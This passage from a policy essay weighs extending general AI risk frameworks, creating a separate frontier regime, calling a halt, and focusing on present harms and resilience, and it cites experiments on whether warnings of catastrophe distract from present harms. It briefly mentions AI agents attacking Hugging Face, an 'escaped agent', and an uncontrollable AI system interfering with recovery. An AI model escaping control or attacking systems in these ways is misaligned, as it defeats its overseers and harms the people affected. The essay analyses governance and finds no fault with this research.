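The best reason to build on the general frameworks is that companies already use them. A developer with an ISO certificate has people who keep risk registers, auditors who visit every year and managers who are used to signing off on residual risk. Extending that system to cover catastrophic risks is easier than starting another. An extension may also gain some legal force without a new law. Barrett and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that courts and insurers may expect a developer to show reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care.

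The two kinds of risk also overlap. The Berkeley profile lists bias that is correlated across society as a severe harm factor, alongside help with weapons and loss of control. Assessors using one extended framework could track such a harm as it grows, whereas with two frameworks, each group of assessors might leave it to the other.

The Berkeley team doesn't think voluntary guidance is enough. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, the team calls for criteria for unacceptable risk, mandatory standards for developers of general-purpose models, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. Since only those developers would have these duties, extending the existing framework this way would look a lot like creating a separate one.

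### The case for a separate regime

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues for safety standards specific to frontier models, registration and reporting for their developers, and enforcement that might include licences. Such a regime could concentrate on a few companies. For example, a regulator with 150 specialists could assign 15 to each of ten developers. If it instead supervised 10,000 organisations that use AI, each would get about 36 minutes of one specialist's time a week.

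The work is also different. A frontier regulator may need biologists with security clearances. It has to revise its tests several times a year and be able to stop a model within hours. An agency that mostly handles complaints about hiring software would struggle to do any of this.

Politics is another reason to keep the frameworks separate. The White House's objection to references to subjects such as diversity has reopened NIST's framework, which also contains advice on catastrophic risk. A separate text on catastrophic risk would be less exposed to disputes about unrelated subjects, and the fairness provisions would be safer from a fight over slowing down AI.

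But any threshold for the frontier regime would exclude some risks. A smaller model with powerful tools might fall below it, and the regime would miss damage that accumulates from thousands of ordinary systems. A regulator that deals with only ten companies would also be more exposed to their influence.

### The case for a halt

Both approaches assume that a developer can manage the risk well enough to continue. Collman, Rogero and Brewer disagree in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. They want developers to estimate the total risk to society, including risks nobody has thought of, and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits.

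A made-up example shows why the total matters. Suppose that without precautions a model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer's list of dangers covers 90% of that risk, its tests detect 90% of what is on the list, and its safeguards stop 95% of what the tests detect. The remaining risk is:

10% × (1 - 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

Perfect safeguards would reduce this risk only to 1.9%, because most of what remains comes from dangers that the developer never listed or never detected. Company frameworks concentrate on the dangers that the developer did list. Collman and colleagues contrast this focus with the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to identify and document unknown risks, which a manager must then accept or plan to reduce.

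They also noticed that Anthropic's policy once included a promise to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and that Anthropic later removed it. The change is small, but a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its chips will find it hard to pause, wherever it sets its thresholds.

Some of the criticism is outdated, because the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues examined date from December 2023 to March 2025 and developers have since replaced several of them. The larger problem is that the total depends on guesses. If the developer in the example believed that its list and its tests each covered 99%, the remaining risk would fall to 0.7%, and no experiment could prove it wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that a published guess is better than a hidden one because other people can criticise it. They are right, but a company is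 unlikely to stop because of a disputed number, and its rivals are even less likely to.

How far to follow them depends mostly on whether one accepts their argument that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Someone who accepts it will find both kinds of framework inadequate unless the frameworks can bring about a halt. A reader who thinks disaster is much less likely could still use the calculation, within either kind of framework, to check whether more safeguards would help or whether the developer should be looking for dangers it has missed.

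### Present harms and resilience

Other critics think catastrophe already gets too much attention. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, published a reply that month. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. The victims of these harms are identifiable, and the law could help them now. A company might also prefer to discuss a hypothetical catastrophe because nobody can yet sue it for one.

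Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the purpose is marketing or fraud, so email filters are a better place to catch fraud than the model. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

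Much of this is good advice regardless of who is right about catastrophe. Better disease surveillance would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, and the hundred hospitals would be safer with a backup for their shared model. AI agents failed at open-ended research in a study Kapoor helped run, which gives some support to the expectation of gradual change.

But slow adoption by the rest of the economy doesn't slow a developer that uses its own models. Claude took on much more of Anthropic's research within six months, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on customers adopting them. Resilience also works best for harms that people can recover from. It offers weaker protection against a loss of control, since an AI system that nobody can stop might interfere with the recovery.

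### Shared managers and separate testers

The case for a single framework is stronger if the same people can do both jobs, and some of the work does overlap. One office can keep the records, protect whistleblowers and coordinate the response to an incident, whether it is a biased ranking or an escaped agent. Saeri and colleagues fitted 98% of the 831 measures into a single set of 23 categories, such as board oversight and incident response. This is only modest evidence of a common method, because they adjusted the categories until most measures fitted.

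They also found that people use the same terms for different work. "Red-teaming" a bank's chatbot might mean a contractor spending a week trying to make it insult customers. For a frontier model, it might mean biologists and hackers spending three months looking for the most dangerous thing it can do. A statistician who is excellent at measuring bias may not know whether a laboratory protocol would work.

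Even a team with the right skills might neglect the rarer risk. Suppose ten people review 60 product launches a year and must also prepare one long evaluation of a frontier model. Every launch has a date and a manager who wants an answer, while the evaluation can usually wait another week. A company could avoid this by giving the evaluation its own staff and budget, with both teams reporting to the same board committee. On this point, the evidence favours shared management but separate tests and specialists.

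### Duties that most firms don't need

A common objection to extending general frameworks is that thousands of ordinary firms would have to assess dangers they could never cause. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues answered this by dividing AI systems into three groups. The full guidance would apply to the few large general-purpose models, and a few parts of it would apply to narrower products built on them. The many small stand-alone systems would be exempt.

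Limiting the full duties to firms that build frontier models could save a lot of money. Suppose the duties cost each firm $2 million a year, and ten of 10,000 firms build frontier models. Applying the duties to all the firms would cost $20 billion a year, compared with $20 million for the ten. A one-hour questionnaire to identify those ten would add about $1 million across all 10,000 firms, at $100 an hour. The objection therefore works against uniform duties, but not against a supplement that most firms can put aside after an hour.

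However, a firm can move between groups. Barrett and colleagues note that fine-tuned versions of a model often have abilities that the original lacks, so a firm would have to repeat the questionnaire after training a model further or giving it new tools. Some exempt organisations, such as the hundred hospitals, would contribute to shared failures, so somebody would still need to know which models they use.

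### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

The critics' claim about attention is partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about its benefits. The researchers then compared how concerned the groups were about different risks.

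The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Evidently, one public worry doesn't have to displace another, at least in the short term. Participants were also much more worried about present harms than about existential ones.

The experiments are less informative about institutions. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but an agency that hires a biologist may have to do without an investigator of discrimination. Some institutions have narrowed their work. The second International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy to concentrate on frontier risks. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These changes fit the critics' argument, but they may reflect a division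 of labour or a change in political mood. Politics can narrow an institution's work without any concern about catastrophe, as when the White House told NIST to remove diversity from its framework.

A better test would track how agencies use their money and staff. If agencies that took on catastrophic risk later pursued fewer discrimination cases than similar agencies that had not, the critics would have strong evidence. In the meantime, a government that wants both kinds of work could give each its own budget and publish what it spends on each.
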